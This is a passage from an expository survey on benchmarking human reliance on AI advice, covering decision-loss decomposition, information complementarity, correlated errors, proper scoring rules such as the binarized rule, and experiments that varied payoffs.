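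Some researchers report the hindsight figure by itself. In *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026) collected 35,613 judgments from 416 people on tasks such as spotting unsafe plans by AI agents. Groups of three people were right 62.5% of the time by plurality vote, and an AI model, Sonnet, was right 65.3% of the time. An "oracle" that picks the right answer whenever either the group or Sonnet has it would reach 78.0%.

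Shi and colleagues then tried to capture some of that gain with rules that choose between the two answers, mostly based on each source's confidence. They tested 260 combinations of data, confidence measure and pairing. Even with the rule that did best on the test data in each combination, the average result was 0.3 percentage points below the better single source. Better rules may exist, but the 12.7-point gap between the AI and the oracle does not measure how much users could have gained. A fair benchmark would count only gains based on what someone could infer before knowing the answers.

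The same caution applies if participants never learned how often the AI is right for each kind of case, because part of their discrimination loss is then due to the instructions.

### Where the reasoning goes wrong

Discrimination loss can arise because people misjudge the AI or because they misjudge themselves, and Guo and colleagues don't separate the two causes. Hullman and colleagues divide losses more finely, by the steps of a decision. A participant starts with a prior, takes in the signal, updates her beliefs and chooses an action, and she can lose part of the attainable score at each step.

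In the earlier flight example, where 20 flights in 100 leave late and the AI is 80% accurate, a participant who sees "delay" should not book, because the chance of a delay is 50%, which is above the 36% threshold. Four participants book anyway, for different reasons.

| Source of loss | What went wrong |
|---|---|
| Prior loss | She thinks only 5 flights in 100 leave late, so she puts the chance after "delay" at 17% |
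| Receiver loss | She misreads the screen and thinks the AI predicted "no delay" |
| Updating loss | She knows all the rates but gives the prediction too little weight, and moves only from 20% to 25% |
| Optimization loss | She correctly arrives at 50% but misjudges which action pays better, or clicks the wrong button |

Each of them gives up 40 cents in expectation, and researchers can't tell them apart from their bookings alone. Stating the base rate would help with the prior loss, a clearer screen with the receiver loss, and a worked example of the payoffs with the optimization loss. To distinguish the losses, researchers can ask participants how common they think delays are, what the AI predicted, and how likely a delay now seems. Hullman and colleagues recommend adding such questions, though they say it is still unclear when researchers can estimate each loss without bias. They also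 warn that a participant may have misunderstood the task altogether. Any test for one of the losses therefore also tests whether participants understood the instructions.

*The Rational Agent Benchmark for Data Visualization* (Wu, Guo and colleagues, 2023), an earlier framework for studying charts, shows how to separate some of these losses numerically. In one example, participants see a temperature forecast and decide whether to salt a car park. Salting on a night without frost costs 10, and failing to salt on a freezing night costs 100. The expected low is always 5°C, but the four equally common forecasts differ in certainty and imply a 0.62%, 4.78%, 10.56% or 15.87% chance of frost.

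Without the forecast, the best policy is never to salt, at an average cost of 7.96 per night. Wu and colleagues call this score, the best attainable from the prior alone, the rational baseline. It differs from the baseline for reliance, in which someone always follows one party. With the forecast, the best policy is to salt on the two riskier kinds of night, which lowers the average cost to 5.69. The forecast is therefore worth 2.27 per night. A display that gives only the expected low is worth nothing because it looks the same every night, so no participant could use it to bring the average cost below 7.96.

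Suppose two participants both salt only when the forecast is least certain, at a cost of 6.09. When asked for the chance of frost, one says "5%" for each of the other three forecasts because she can't tell them apart. The other gives the correct chance for all four. Wu and colleagues ask how well an ideal agent could do using only a participant's own responses. With the first participant's estimates, the agent would also pay 6.09, so her whole shortfall of 0.40 comes from information she didn't get from the display. The agent would pay 5.69 with the second participant's estimates, so her shortfall comes from failing to act on information she had.

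### What each party adds to the other

The same idea can measure what an AI knows that its users don't. Guo, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Explaining and Improving Information Complementarities in Multi-Agent Decision-Making*, assume that any information people use will show up somewhere in the pattern of their decisions. Let D be those decisions, V a further piece of information such as the AI's prediction, and R(·) the best expected score from the information in brackets. Then

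added value of V = R(D and V) − R(D).

If this value is close to zero, either V is useless for the task or people are already using the information it contains. If it is large, people could in theory do much better by using V. Swapping the roles gives the value that human judgment adds to the AI's. In a demonstration with chest X-rays, radiologists' reports and each of five AI models contained useful information that the other lacked.

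A second demonstration used videos that Groh and colleagues (2022) had shown to 5,524 people, who judged whether each was a deepfake. The AI's predictions contained about 65% of all the usable information, and people's unaided judgments contained about 15%. After people saw the AI's predictions, their final judgments contained only about 30%, less than half as much as the predictions alone. Better use of one visible clue, a flickering face, would have improved people's judgments more than it would have improved the AI's predictions.

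Information value should also help in choosing an AI. Guo and colleagues tested this with 421 participants, who each estimated the prices of 12 houses and then revised their estimates with help from one of two AIs. Two of the six facts about each house had meaningless labels ("Feature X" and "Feature Y"), so participants could learn little from them. One AI used all six facts, with noise added to weaken it, and the other used only the four that participants understood. The two AIs' average errors were almost the same, at 14.3% and 14.5%, but the six-fact AI could add far more to human judgment.

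The six-fact AI reduced participants' errors by 6.24 percentage points on average, compared with 5.96 for the four-fact AI. This small advantage seems to depend entirely on a new kind of explanation that highlighted the facts that gave the AI information people lacked. With those highlights, the reductions were 6.94 points for the six-fact AI and 5.31 for the four-fact AI. If the groups were about equal in size, the reductions without the highlights were about 5.9 and 6.3 points. Guo and colleagues point out that they built the difference between the AIs into the experiment, so the experiment shows that the idea can work but not how often it will.

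People can also be worse off with advice that contains new information. Amin, Bennouna and colleagues (2026), in *A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration*, prove that for common scoring rules such as squared error,

gain from assistance = added value of the AI's information − cost of misusing it.

People misuse an AI's advice when they treat it as independent of what they already know. A doctor may read a scan, see that the AI agrees, and become much more confident, although the AI looked at the same scan. The damage depends on the overlap, which is the share of the AI's evidence that the person already has. In a model of this misuse, the advice always helps when the overlap is below one half, but advice from a weak AI does harm when the overlap is above one half.

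Suppose the user already knows two-thirds of the AI's evidence, and her own evidence is as precise as the prior. By Amin and colleagues' formulas, an AI less than two-thirds as precise as she is makes her decisions worse. Between that point and about 1.1 times her precision, she and the AI do better together than either does alone. Above that range, the AI does better without her. These thresholds come from a stylized model that Amin and colleagues have not yet tested on data. A user who allowed for the overlap in evidence would never lose by seeing the advice.

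### When people and AI make the same mistakes

Overlap in mistakes also limits the benchmark. Suppose an AI is right about 80% of yes-or-no questions and a person about 70%. If their mistakes are unrelated, the person is right and the AI wrong on 14% of questions, and an ideal user may be able to recognize some of them. If the person also gets wrong everything that the AI gets wrong, the person's answers can't improve on the AI's, so always following the AI is both the baseline and the benchmark. Bansal and colleagues suspected that something like this had happened in earlier experiments with very accurate AIs.

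The data from Shi and colleagues are more encouraging about people working without AI. The correlation between human and AI errors was 0.41, compared with 0.60 between the errors of two AI models, Sonnet and Gemini. But people who had help from an AI made mistakes more like its own. On questions that Sonnet got wrong, unaided groups were right 36.7% of the time, while groups who had seen three candidate answers from Sonnet were right only 20.6% of the time. The aided groups did better on questions that Sonnet got right, so overall accuracy was almost the same, at 62.5% without help and 61.7% with it. Reporting only overall accuracy would therefore have hidden the loss of useful corrections. Shi and colleagues treat these as observational comparisons, which don't prove that the assistance caused the change.

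Correlated errors matter even more when the user doesn't know how good the AI is. Byun and Wilder (2026), in *Robust Human-AI Complementarity under Uncertainty*, imagine someone who makes a numerical forecast and wants a rule for using the AI's forecast that will never leave her worse off on average than ignoring it. If she knew exactly how both forecasts relate to the truth, any new information in the AI's would help her. If she knows only that the AI is at least somewhat informative, she can still be sure of a gain when the two sets of errors are uncorrelated or negatively correlated. With positive correlation, she needs

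γ < δ × (noise variance of her forecasts ÷ total variance of her forecasts),

where γ is the largest covariance between the errors that she considers possible, and δ is the smallest covariance between the AI's forecast and the truth. If a quarter of the variance in her forecasts is noise, δ has to be more than four times γ. The better she is at forecasting, the more she must know about the AI before she can safely use it.

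In data on forecasting and social science, Byun and Wilder found that human and language-model errors are positively correlated. Telling the model to focus on factors others might have missed reduced the correlation but didn't reliably remove it. A participant in such a task who has read nothing about the AI's accuracy may therefore have a good reason to ignore it. If researchers compare her with a benchmark calculated from the full data, they will record a reliance loss, even though she couldn't have known that following the AI was safe.

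## Paying for honest probability reports

A booking shows only that a participant's belief is below a threshold, so a researcher can't tell someone who thinks a delay is 5% likely from someone who thinks it is 35% likely. Asking for the probability lets the researcher tell them apart. A participant who reports a 30% chance of delay should book under the flight payoffs, where the threshold is 36%, and under accuracy scoring, where it is 50%. A wedding guest with the same belief should turn the flight down if she considers a late arrival four times as bad as passing up an on-time flight, because her threshold is then 20%. The researcher can therefore score one report under many assumptions about how bad each error is, although people don't always act on the probabilities they report.

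Probability reports can also show that the AI influenced a participant whose decision stayed the same. Suppose a participant thinks a delay is 55% likely, sees the AI predict "delay", and revises her estimate to 95%. Under accuracy scoring she would turn the flight down either way, so the switch rate would not capture the change in her estimate.

All of this depends on people reporting what they believe. Researchers usually encourage honesty by paying for accurate reports, but some payment schemes that look reasonable reward exaggeration.

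### The quadratic rule

The best-known proper scoring rule is the quadratic rule, which Hossain and Okui (2009), in *The Binarized Scoring Rule of Belief Elicitation*, credit to a 1950 paper by Brier. Let r be the reported probability of a delay, with θ again equal to 1 for a late flight and 0 for an on-time one. Then

score = 1 − (θ − r)².

A participant who believes that the chance of a delay is p expects to score

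p × [1 − (1 − r)²] + (1 − p) × [1 − r²] = 1 − p × (1 − p) − (r − p)².

Her report affects only the last term, which is zero when r equals p and lowers her expected score otherwise. Reporting p is therefore the only way to maximize her expected score, which makes the rule strictly proper. If her belief is 0.7, her expected score is 0.79 when she reports 0.7 and 0.70 when she reports 1.

Now suppose the researchers drop the square and pay one minus the distance between the report and the outcome. This seems just as fair, and it is easier to explain: participants start with a dollar and lose a cent for every percentage point by which they miss. The expected score becomes

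p × r + (1 − p) × (1 − r) = (1 − p) + (2p − 1) × r,

which rises steadily with r whenever p is above one half. A participant with a belief of 0.7 now expects 0.58 if she is honest and 0.70 if she reports 1. Anyone who thinks a delay is even slightly more likely than not should report 100%.

Under this rule, a participant who gives the AI only modest weight maximizes her pay by reporting 100% after it predicts "delay". So even if most participants report 100%, their reports are not evidence that they trust the AI too much.

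### Which mistakes cost the most

A researcher can turn the payoffs of any decision into a proper scoring rule. She takes the participant's report, works out the best action for someone with that belief, and pays whatever that action earns. The participant can't expect to gain by misreporting, because an honest report leads the researcher to the best action given the participant's actual belief. With the flight payoffs, a report below 36% counts as booking and a report above 36% counts as not booking. The rule is not strictly proper, since reports of 5% and 35% always earn the same amount.

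*Proper and Optimal Scoring Rules for Risk-Averse Agents* (2026) cites Savage's 1971 result that, when the number of outcomes is finite, proper scoring rules correspond to convex functions of the participant's belief p. Each function gives the expected score from reporting honestly. For the quadratic rule it is 1 − p × (1 − p), a smooth curve with its lowest point at 50%. For the flight payoffs it is two straight lines that meet in a corner at 36%. The expected score from any fixed report, plotted against belief, is a straight line that touches this curve at the reported value. Misreporting lowers the expected score by the gap between the line and the curve at the participant's actual belief. This loss is large where the curve bends sharply and zero where it is straight.

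Three proper rules illustrate the difference. The logarithmic rule pays the logarithm of the probability that the participant gave to the outcome that occurred. Healy (2026), in *ExpEcon Methods*, lists it among the standard options. The rules use different units, so the figures below can be compared only within a column.

| Belief and report | Quadratic | Logarithmic | Flight payoffs |
|---|---|---|---|
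| Believes 50%, reports 60% | 0.01 | 0.02 | 0 |
| Believes 30%, reports 40% | 0.01 | 0.02 | 0.16 |
| Believes 11%, reports 1% | 0.01 | 0.17 | 0 |

Under the quadratic rule, a ten-point error reduces the expected payoff by the same amount whatever the true probability. Under the logarithmic rule, the reduction is far larger when the true probability is close to 0% or 100%. Under the flight payoffs, the error matters only if it puts the estimate on the wrong side of 36%.

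The choice of rule can therefore reverse a comparison between two AI displays. Suppose the first leads people to report 80% for flights with a 70% chance of delay, and the second leads them to report 38% for flights with a 33% chance. The second display scores better under the quadratic rule because its error is smaller. The first does better under the flight payoffs because its error costs nothing, while the second's costs about 8 cents a flight.

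The quadratic rule can also be interpreted in terms of decisions. Suppose a threshold is drawn uniformly at random between 0 and 1, and action is taken if the participant's report, r, exceeds it. The charge is the threshold for a false alarm and one minus the threshold for a miss. On average, this comes to r² ÷ 2 if the event doesn't happen and (1 − r)² ÷ 2 if it does, which is half the quadratic penalty. A researcher who ranks displays by the quadratic rule therefore gives equal weight to every threshold, including some that no traveller has.

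*Proper and Optimal Scoring Rules for Risk-Averse Agents*, part of the work on optimizing scoring rules, points out that a proper rule, though it rewards honesty, may pay too little to make becoming informed worthwhile. Suppose a participant starts at 50%, and studying the screen would move her to either 30% or 70%. With a dollar at stake under the quadratic rule, studying raises her expected pay from 75 to 79 cents. If it feels like 5 cents' worth of work, she will skip it and honestly report 50%. If she instead earned a dollar for a correct yes-or-no answer, studying would raise her expected pay from 50 to 70 cents. That is a much stronger incentive, but her answer wouldn't show whether she was 70% or 95% sure.

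### Risk aversion and the binarized rule

The proof for the quadratic rule assumes that participants care only about their average earnings. With a dollar at stake, a participant who reports 70% receives 91 cents if the flight is late and 51 cents if it isn't, whereas reporting 50% guarantees her 75 cents. *Belief elicitation and learning* (Holt, 2026) describes this as the main problem with the rule, because a risk-averse person can remove all the risk by giving every outcome the same probability.

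Most people wouldn't go that far. If a participant's satisfaction grows with the square root of her payment, and she believes the chance of a delay is 70%, she does best by reporting about 65%. In a reliance experiment, a researcher could easily mistake the lower report for doubt about the AI.

Hossain and Okui's binarized scoring rule pays participants in chances of winning a fixed prize, and works as follows:

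1. The participant sees the information and reports a probability r.
2. The outcome becomes known. Her loss is (1 − r)² if the event happened and r² if it didn't.
3. A computer draws a number between 0 and 1, with every value equally likely.
4. She wins the prize if her loss is smaller than the number drawn. Otherwise she gets nothing, or a smaller prize.

A report of 80% gives her a loss of 0.04 if the event happens, so she has a 96% chance of the prize. If it doesn't happen, her loss is 0.64 and her chance is 36%. When the true probability is 80%, her overall chance is 0.8 × 96% + 0.2 × 36% = 84%.

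Risk aversion drops out because only two payments are possible. If u measures her satisfaction,

expected satisfaction = u(nothing) + P(win) × [u(prize) − u(nothing)].

Anyone who prefers the prize to nothing should therefore maximize P(win), however much she dislikes risk. P(win) is one minus her expected loss, or 1 − p × (1 − p) − (r − p)². This is the same formula as for the quadratic rule, and its only maximum is at r = p.

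Hossain and Okui tested both rules on problems with known probabilities, and participants' reports were closer to the truth under the binarized rule. When they asked participants for the average value of a random quantity, the two rules did equally well, as the theory predicts. They also mention a less favourable 1999 experiment, in which paying people in lottery tickets did not make them act as if they were indifferent to risk.

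The binarized rule doesn't work if a participant has her own stake in the outcome. Someone with a ticket for the flight might overstate the chance of a delay, because she would especially like to win money if she were stuck at the airport. This problem is unlikely with imaginary flights, but it could matter in experiments with professionals and real cases.

### What people do when they see the payoffs

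In *Belief Elicitation and Behavioral Incentive Compatibility*, Danz, Vesterlund and Wilson (2022) tested the binarized rule on a question with an obvious answer. Students at the University of Pittsburgh saw a red urn and a blue urn. The experimenters selected one at random and told participants the chance that it was red, for example 8 in 10. In each of ten rounds, participants first reported how likely it was that the selected urn was red. An honest participant would repeat the chance they had been told, and Danz and colleagues counted any other answer as a false report.

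Every participant read that reporting their most accurate guess would give them the largest chance of winning the $8 prize. Groups of about 60 differed in what else they learned about the payoffs. The "Information" group read a description of the procedure and saw the chance of winning with each urn for every position of the slider. A second group also had a calculator that combined the two chances into one. The "No Information" group saw no numbers except the size of the prize. The "Feedback" group started with the same information as the "No Information" group, but learned after each round what chance of winning their reports had given them. The "Description" group read how the procedure worked, without numerical examples.

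| Group | False reports, all priors | Prior of 50% | Other priors | Other priors: moved toward 50% | Other priors: moved toward nearer extreme |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Information | 41.5% | 24.6% | 52.8% | 28.3% | 17.2% |
| Calculator | 32.5% | 21.6% | 39.8% | 16.9% | 16.4% |
| No Information | 21.7% | 23.7% | 20.3% | 5.8% | 10.8% |
| Feedback, first two rounds | 21.7% | 23.6% | 20.0% | 3.1% | 15.4% |
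| Feedback, last two rounds | 34.2% | 25.5% | 40.6% | 8.7% | 27.5% |
| Description | 24.5% | 19.6% | 27.8% | 10.8% | 13.1% |

Participants who saw the full payoffs (the Information group) gave about twice as many false reports as those who saw none (the No Information group). In the Information group, 15% were honest in all ten rounds, compared with half of the No Information group. False reports in the Information group were off by an average of 17 percentage points. Both groups answered the same question, so confusion about it can't explain the difference between them.

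The likely explanation is that misreporting costs so little. With a true chance of 80%, the options are as follows.

| Report | Chance of prize if urn is red | Chance of prize if urn is blue | Overall chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 96% | 36% | 84% |
| 70% | 91% | 51% | 83% |
| 60% | 84% | 64% | 80% |
| 50% | 75% | 75% | 75% |

By reporting 70% instead of the true 80%, a participant lowers her chance of winning an $8 prize by 5 percentage points if the urn is red and raises it by 15 if the urn is blue. That looks like a good trade unless she weights the two outcomes by their probabilities, and even then she loses only one point on average. That point is worth 8 cents, and because only one guess in fifteen counted for payment, the expected cost of the false report was about half a cent. Some participants said they kept reporting 50% because it gave them a 75% chance of winning whichever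 urn came up.

The calculator did the weighting for participants. False reports fell somewhat and the pull toward 50% disappeared, but false reports were still much more common than in the No Information group. Danz and colleagues estimate that trouble combining the two chances accounts for about a quarter of the Information group's false reports on priors other than 50%, and that another 37% or so come from other effects of the payoffs, such as a wish to hedge. Their measure of risk aversion didn't predict who misreported.

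In the Feedback group, false reports became more common as participants learned the payoffs, which fits the idea that knowing the payoff details causes false reports. Danz and colleagues also count this increase as evidence of bias toward the center. The data support that conclusion less well, because in the last two rounds, reports that moved toward the nearer extreme were three times as common as reports that moved toward 50%.

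In another test, Danz and colleagues removed the question about beliefs. They showed 162 people eleven pairs of lottery tickets with the same winning chances as the binarized rule, and told them how likely each ticket in the pair was to count. Most people didn't pick the pair with the highest overall chance of winning. When the red ticket had a 20% chance of counting, about half picked a pair that corresponded to a report closer to 50%. Difficulty expressing a belief can't explain these choices, because no one was asked for one. Many people apparently preferred the safer-looking pair, or couldn't see which pair was best.

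Later questions in the main experiment were closer to a reliance study, because participants saw balls drawn from the selected urn and had to update their probability estimates. When the correct posterior was neither central nor extreme, 11.6% of the Information group's reports were exactly 50%, compared with 2.9% in the No Information group.

This bias can hide real differences between groups. Danz and colleagues repeated an earlier study of gender and competition and found that men were 15 percentage points more confident of winning a tournament than women who had performed equally well. When participants saw the payoff details of the binarized rule, the gap was only 4 points and no longer statistically significant. The bias could also hide part of the effect of AI advice. If the advice moves people's true beliefs from 50% to 80%, but a quarter of them still report 50%, the average reported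 change will be 22.5 points instead of 30. A researcher would conclude that people had given the AI too little weight.

### Whether paying for beliefs helps

Agyeah, Samad and Trujano-Ochoa (2025), in *Replication Report of "Belief Elicitation and Behavioral Incentive Compatibility"*, reanalyzed the original data and confirmed the bias toward the center. Their result makes an error in the original analysis unlikely, but it doesn't show that other participants would behave the same way.

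*A Horserace of Methods for Eliciting Induced Beliefs Online* (Banko-Ferran, Burdea and Woon, 2026) compared the binarized rule with asking people without paying them for accuracy, and with the Becker-DeGroot-Marschak mechanism. In the latter, a participant reports the chance of an event and a computer draws a chance at random. If the drawn chance is higher than her report, she plays a lottery with that chance of winning. Otherwise, she wins if the event happens. An honest report always gets her the better of the two bets.

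Both paid methods took participants more time and effort than the unpaid question, and neither clearly improved accuracy. Reports under the binarized rule had systematically larger errors than unpaid reports, and the Becker-DeGroot-Marschak mechanism also reduced accuracy, though by less. People who were good at reasoning about probabilities did better than others under the Becker-DeGroot-Marschak mechanism, but not under the binarized rule. According to *Do We Need Complex Incentives for Belief Elicitation Online?*, a summary from the research centre that published the paper, participants who found the Becker-DeGroot-Marschak mechanism difficult often worked harder and became more accurate.

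These results matter more for reliance experiments than for laboratory studies of students, because reliance experiments usually recruit participants online. But they don't settle the case against payment. Danz and colleagues cite several older studies in which paid reports were better than unpaid ones. *Belief elicitation* (2015) compared unpaid reports with five paid methods in a two-player game. The unpaid reports were just as accurate, but the paid ones better predicted what people then did. A researcher who wants to know whether beliefs about an AI explain decisions to follow it may therefore still have a reason to pay.

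### How much of the rule to reveal

Hullman and colleagues want researchers to tell participants how their answers will be scored. But explaining the binarized scoring rule in detail appears to make people report their probabilities less honestly.

The conflict is partly about what participants need to know. A participant needs the payoffs to decide whether to book a flight, but she doesn't need the formula to report a probability, because her best report under any proper scoring rule is her own belief. If the researchers truthfully tell her that reporting her best guess maximizes her chance of winning, she knows enough to find the normative decision. The No Information group was told this, so the researchers can fairly call its false reports mistakes.

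She still can't tell how much effort the question deserves, since a better estimate might raise her chance of winning by one percentage point or by twenty. She also has to take the researchers' word that an honest report gives her the best chance. Danz and colleagues call the approach "jarring to the general philosophy of incentivized decision-making", and they have a point, because if people are honest only while they can't see the incentives, something other than the incentives is making them honest.

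As a compromise, their Description group read that the computer would draw two random numbers. Participants would win if the urn was red and their report was higher than the smaller number, or if the urn was blue and their report was lower than the larger number. This is the binarized rule in another form, and anyone with enough mathematics can work out the chances of winning. The rate of false reports was 24.5%, close to the 21.7% in the No Information group. But Danz and colleagues doubt that participants understood the incentives, because people behaved so differently when they were shown the chances as numbers. The description makes the experiment transparent, but it probably doesn't help most participants reason about the incentives any more than the bare assurance does.

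Danz and colleagues prefer to ask for less precise answers and make mistakes cost more. If a theory predicts different behaviour above and below a 30% chance, they suggest asking only whether the chance is above 30%. For the flight payoffs, the question is whether the chance of delay exceeds 36%, and a participant answers it by booking or not. Someone who correctly believes the chance is 50% loses 40 cents if she books. Under a quadratic rule with a dollar at stake, she would lose 4 cents by reporting 30%. The booking decision gives her a much stronger reason to be careful, but the researcher can no longer evaluate her answer under other costs.

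Holt regards binarization as a "band-aid" and favours a menu of choices. Participants might choose between winning a prize if the flight is late and having a 10% chance of winning it, then a 20% chance, and so on. Where they switch shows their belief, and each choice is easy to understand. But a menu takes time, which is a serious drawback if researchers want two beliefs about each of many cases.

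Experiments that pay for both a decision and a probability report must also keep the payment for the report from affecting the decision. *Nondistortionary Belief Elicitation* (2025) shows that paying for a belief about the result of a choice can distort the choice. Suppose a traveller chooses between a flight and a train that is always on time, and also earns money for predicting her arrival time. She might take the train because its arrival is easy to predict. Asking whether the flight will be late avoids this, because the answer doesn't depend on what she chooses. Researchers can also tell her about the prediction question only after she has chosen.

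### Beliefs about an AI of unknown reliability

Kovach and colleagues designed their 2026 experiment on AI advice with the findings of Danz and colleagues in mind. They recruited 377 people in the United States through the online recruitment platform Prolific and showed each of them 160 photographs of faces. For each photograph, participants reported the chance that the person was over 21, saw an "AI Assistant" announce "More likely Over 21" or "More likely Under 21", and could then revise their report. They earned $6 plus a chance at a $6 bonus, determined by applying the binarized rule to one randomly chosen report.

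Kovach and colleagues told participants that truthful reports would maximize their chance of the bonus, and offered the details of the payment rule only at the end. This seems to have worked reasonably well. Reports of 46% to 50% were the least common on the first question, at 2.5%, so there was no sign that participants shifted their reports toward 50%. But the study had no comparison group that received the full details. The money also can't have mattered much, because each participant gave 320 reports, and misstating one by ten percentage points cost about a fiftieth of a cent in expectation.

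Half of the participants were told nothing about the AI's reliability. The others read that it was right about 76% of the time, that it identified 83% of the people over 21 and 70% of those under 21, and that it used only the photograph. Neither group was told the base rate, which was 50%. A very careful reader could have estimated it from the three percentages, which imply that about 46% of the people were over 21. The gap between 46% and 50% is due to rounding.

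The information made little difference. When asked afterwards how often the AI had been right, participants who had read "76%" said 68% on average, and those who had read no figure said 67%. Both groups revised their reports in much the same way. The table shows average revisions for four kinds of case. The last column shows the revision Bayes' rule implies for a participant who knew the AI's accuracy for each age group and treated its advice as independent of her own impression.

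| AI's advice | First report | Second report | Bayes' rule, if independent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Over 21 | 2.5% | 32% | 7% |
| Over 21 | about 45% | about 53% | 69% |
| Under 21 | about 55% | about 47% | 23% |
| Under 21 | 98% | 78% | 91% |

By this standard, participants changed their probability reports too much when they had been almost certain and far too little when they had been unsure. When the AI agreed with a confident first report, they hardly changed it.

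The standard is doubtful, though. The AI's advice and the participant's first report were based on the same photograph, so they weren't independent. Her first report may also have been overconfident. First reports were on the correct side of 50% only 61.8% of the time, yet 14.1% of them were between 96% and 100%. A participant who knows that she is often wrong when she feels certain should change her mind readily when the AI disagrees. A fairer standard would use the actual share of people over 21 for each combination of first report and advice.

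Kovach and colleagues found that two other models described the average revisions better than a flexible version of Bayes' rule. In one, a participant treats the advice as a constraint on what she should believe. If "More likely Over 21" means at least 50% to her, a first report of 70% already satisfies the constraint, so she doesn't change it. If her first report was 20%, she moves part of the way toward 50%. In practice, the cut-off after "Over 21" was about 62%. People whose first report was above that didn't revise it, and the averages in the table are close to what they would be if everyone below it had moved halfway toward it. After "Under 21", the cut-off was about 31%, and people above it moved roughly a third of the way toward it.

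Revising raised the share of reports on the correct side of 50% to 66.2%, but the AI's advice was correct for 76.3% of the photographs, and 91% of participants were less accurate than the AI even after seeing its advice. This gap isn't enough to show underreliance among the half who had no information about the AI, because they had no reason to assume it was so accurate. The evidence of underreliance is stronger for the other half, who had read that the AI was right 76% of the time and better than most people. Their final reports were no more accurate than those of the first group.

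Agarwal, Moehring, Rajpurkar and Salz collected probabilities from professionals in a 2023 study of radiologists who read X-rays with help from an AI. As Kovach and colleagues describe the study, the model that fitted the radiologists' reports best was a modified form of Bayes' rule. In a simple version,

posterior odds = (first odds)^a × (strength of the AI's evidence)^b,

where the strength is how many times more likely the AI's output is if the disease is present than if it is absent. Bayes' rule sets a and b to 1. Agarwal and colleagues found that radiologists gave the AI's evidence too little weight relative to their own judgment, which they call automation neglect. The radiologists also seemed to treat the AI's assessment as independent of their own, although both came from the same X-ray.

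Suppose a radiologist puts the chance of disease at 20%, and the AI's output is four times as likely if the disease is present as if it is absent. If the AI's evidence is independent of hers, she should give it full weight and move to 50%. If she gives it half weight (b = 1/2), she moves to 33%. If her threshold for ordering further tests is 10%, she orders them at 20%, 33% and 50% alike, so researchers can't tell from her decision how she used the AI.

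The two errors also partly offset each other, since treating overlapping evidence as independent moves a radiologist's estimate too far and giving the AI less weight moves it back. A radiologist who knows that the evidence overlaps, but can't tell by how much on a particular X-ray, might deliberately discount the AI's assessment by a similar amount. Her low weight on the AI would then be a reasonable response to what she knows, even though it would be estimated as neglect.

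## What happened when experiments changed the payoffs

If payoffs determine the best way to use an AI, people who understand the payoffs should respond when a researcher changes them. Experiments that tested this had mixed results. Larger rewards reduced the amount of wrong advice people accepted in one experiment, increased it in another, and had very little effect in several others.

Most of these experiments changed the reward for right answers in general. Fogliato, Fazelpour and colleagues (2022), in *Homophily and Incentive Effects in Use of Algorithms*, instead made one kind of right answer worth more than the other, which tests more directly whether people respond to error costs.

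### Rewarding one right answer more than the other

Participants read profiles of criminal defendants and predicted whether police would rearrest each one within three years. After answering, they saw an AI's estimate of the probability of rearrest and its yes-or-no prediction, and could change their answers. For the last 15 cases, the researchers paid for right answers under one of three schemes, all of which paid nothing for wrong answers.

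| Scheme | Right "rearrest" | Right "no rearrest" | Predict rearrest if its probability is above |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Rearrest" pays more | $0.36 | $0.18 | 1/3 |
| Equal rewards | $0.27 | $0.27 | 1/2 |
| "No rearrest" pays more | $0.18 | $0.36 | 2/3 |

The thresholds follow from the formula given earlier. When correctly predicting "rearrest" pays more, a participant forgoes 18 cents with a false alarm and 36 cents with a miss, so the threshold is 0.18 ÷ 0.54, or one third. Swapping the rewards moves the threshold to two thirds.

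For all participants, the AI's prediction switched from "no rearrest" to "rearrest" when it estimated a 50% chance of rearrest, but that threshold maximizes expected pay only when the rewards for the two correct answers are equal. Suppose the AI estimates a 40% chance and predicts "no rearrest". A participant who earns more for correctly predicting "rearrest" expects 10.8 cents if she agrees and 14.4 cents if she disagrees, so agreeing is a mistake even if she trusts the estimate completely. At 60%, a participant who earns more for correctly predicting "no rearrest" would lose the same amount in expected pay by agreeing. Fogliato and colleagues expected unequal rewards to make people rely more on the AI, but for anyone maximizing her pay, they were a reason to agree with its predictions less often.

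Before seeing the AI's prediction, participants predicted rearrest in 57% to 59% of cases under all three reward schemes. The schemes also had no detectable effect on how often participants agreed with the AI or switched to its answer. Yet 90% of participants could correctly state the rewards afterwards, and excluding the other 10% didn't change the result.

The experiment had obvious limits. Of the 862 people recruited, 369 failed attention checks. The remaining 493 were spread over 18 groups, because Fogliato and colleagues also varied how often the AI agreed with participants early on and whether participants learned the outcomes of practice cases. Still, each scheme had about 160 people, and the experiment did detect other effects. In one comparison, people who had learned the practice outcomes agreed with the AI on 66% of later cases, compared with 76% for people who had not.

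Fogliato and colleagues suggest that the rewards may have been too small. This explanation is less convincing for the group that was paid more for correct predictions of "no rearrest". About nine of the 15 defendants were not rearrested, so always predicting "no rearrest" would have earned $3.24. Participants predicted rearrest roughly 58% of the time and were right roughly 58% of the time, which would have earned about $2.38. The difference is almost a fifth of the average pay of $4.40. The group that was paid more for correct predictions of "rearrest" could not have gained by always giving that answer, because it would have earned $2.16, slightly less than the $2.32 from answering as participants did.

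Participants may have said what they thought would happen. Of those with unequal rewards who were asked, 60% said the rewards had influenced their predictions slightly or not at all. A researcher who judged these people by the payment rule would find many mistakes, but they may not have been trying to maximize their rewards.

### The price of effort

Rewards can also affect whether people check an answer. Under the acceptance rule of Holstein and colleagues, described earlier, a participant should accept the AI's answer unless her own is more likely to be right by more than λ ÷ (γ + β), where λ is the cost of her effort, γ is the reward for a right answer, and β is the penalty for a wrong one. Researchers usually state the reward and sometimes the penalty, but they almost never know the cost of effort.

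Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022), in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, had already tested the idea with mazes. In one experiment, 114 people looked for the exits of difficult mazes with help from a simulated AI. They earned 1 cent for each maze they got right in one half of the session and 50 cents in the other. They accepted fewer of the AI's wrong answers when the reward was larger. Highlighting the AI's route reduced overreliance even more, presumably because it made the answer easier to check.

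Vasconcelos and colleagues also put a monetary value on effort. They offered 76 people a choice between a maze with only the AI's answer, for 100 credits, and a maze with an explanation too, for fewer credits. They adjusted the lower offer after each choice to find how much pay people would give up for the explanation. On mazes of medium difficulty, people gave up about 19 credits more for a highlighted route than for a written explanation, or 1.9 cents a maze at the experiment's exchange rate.

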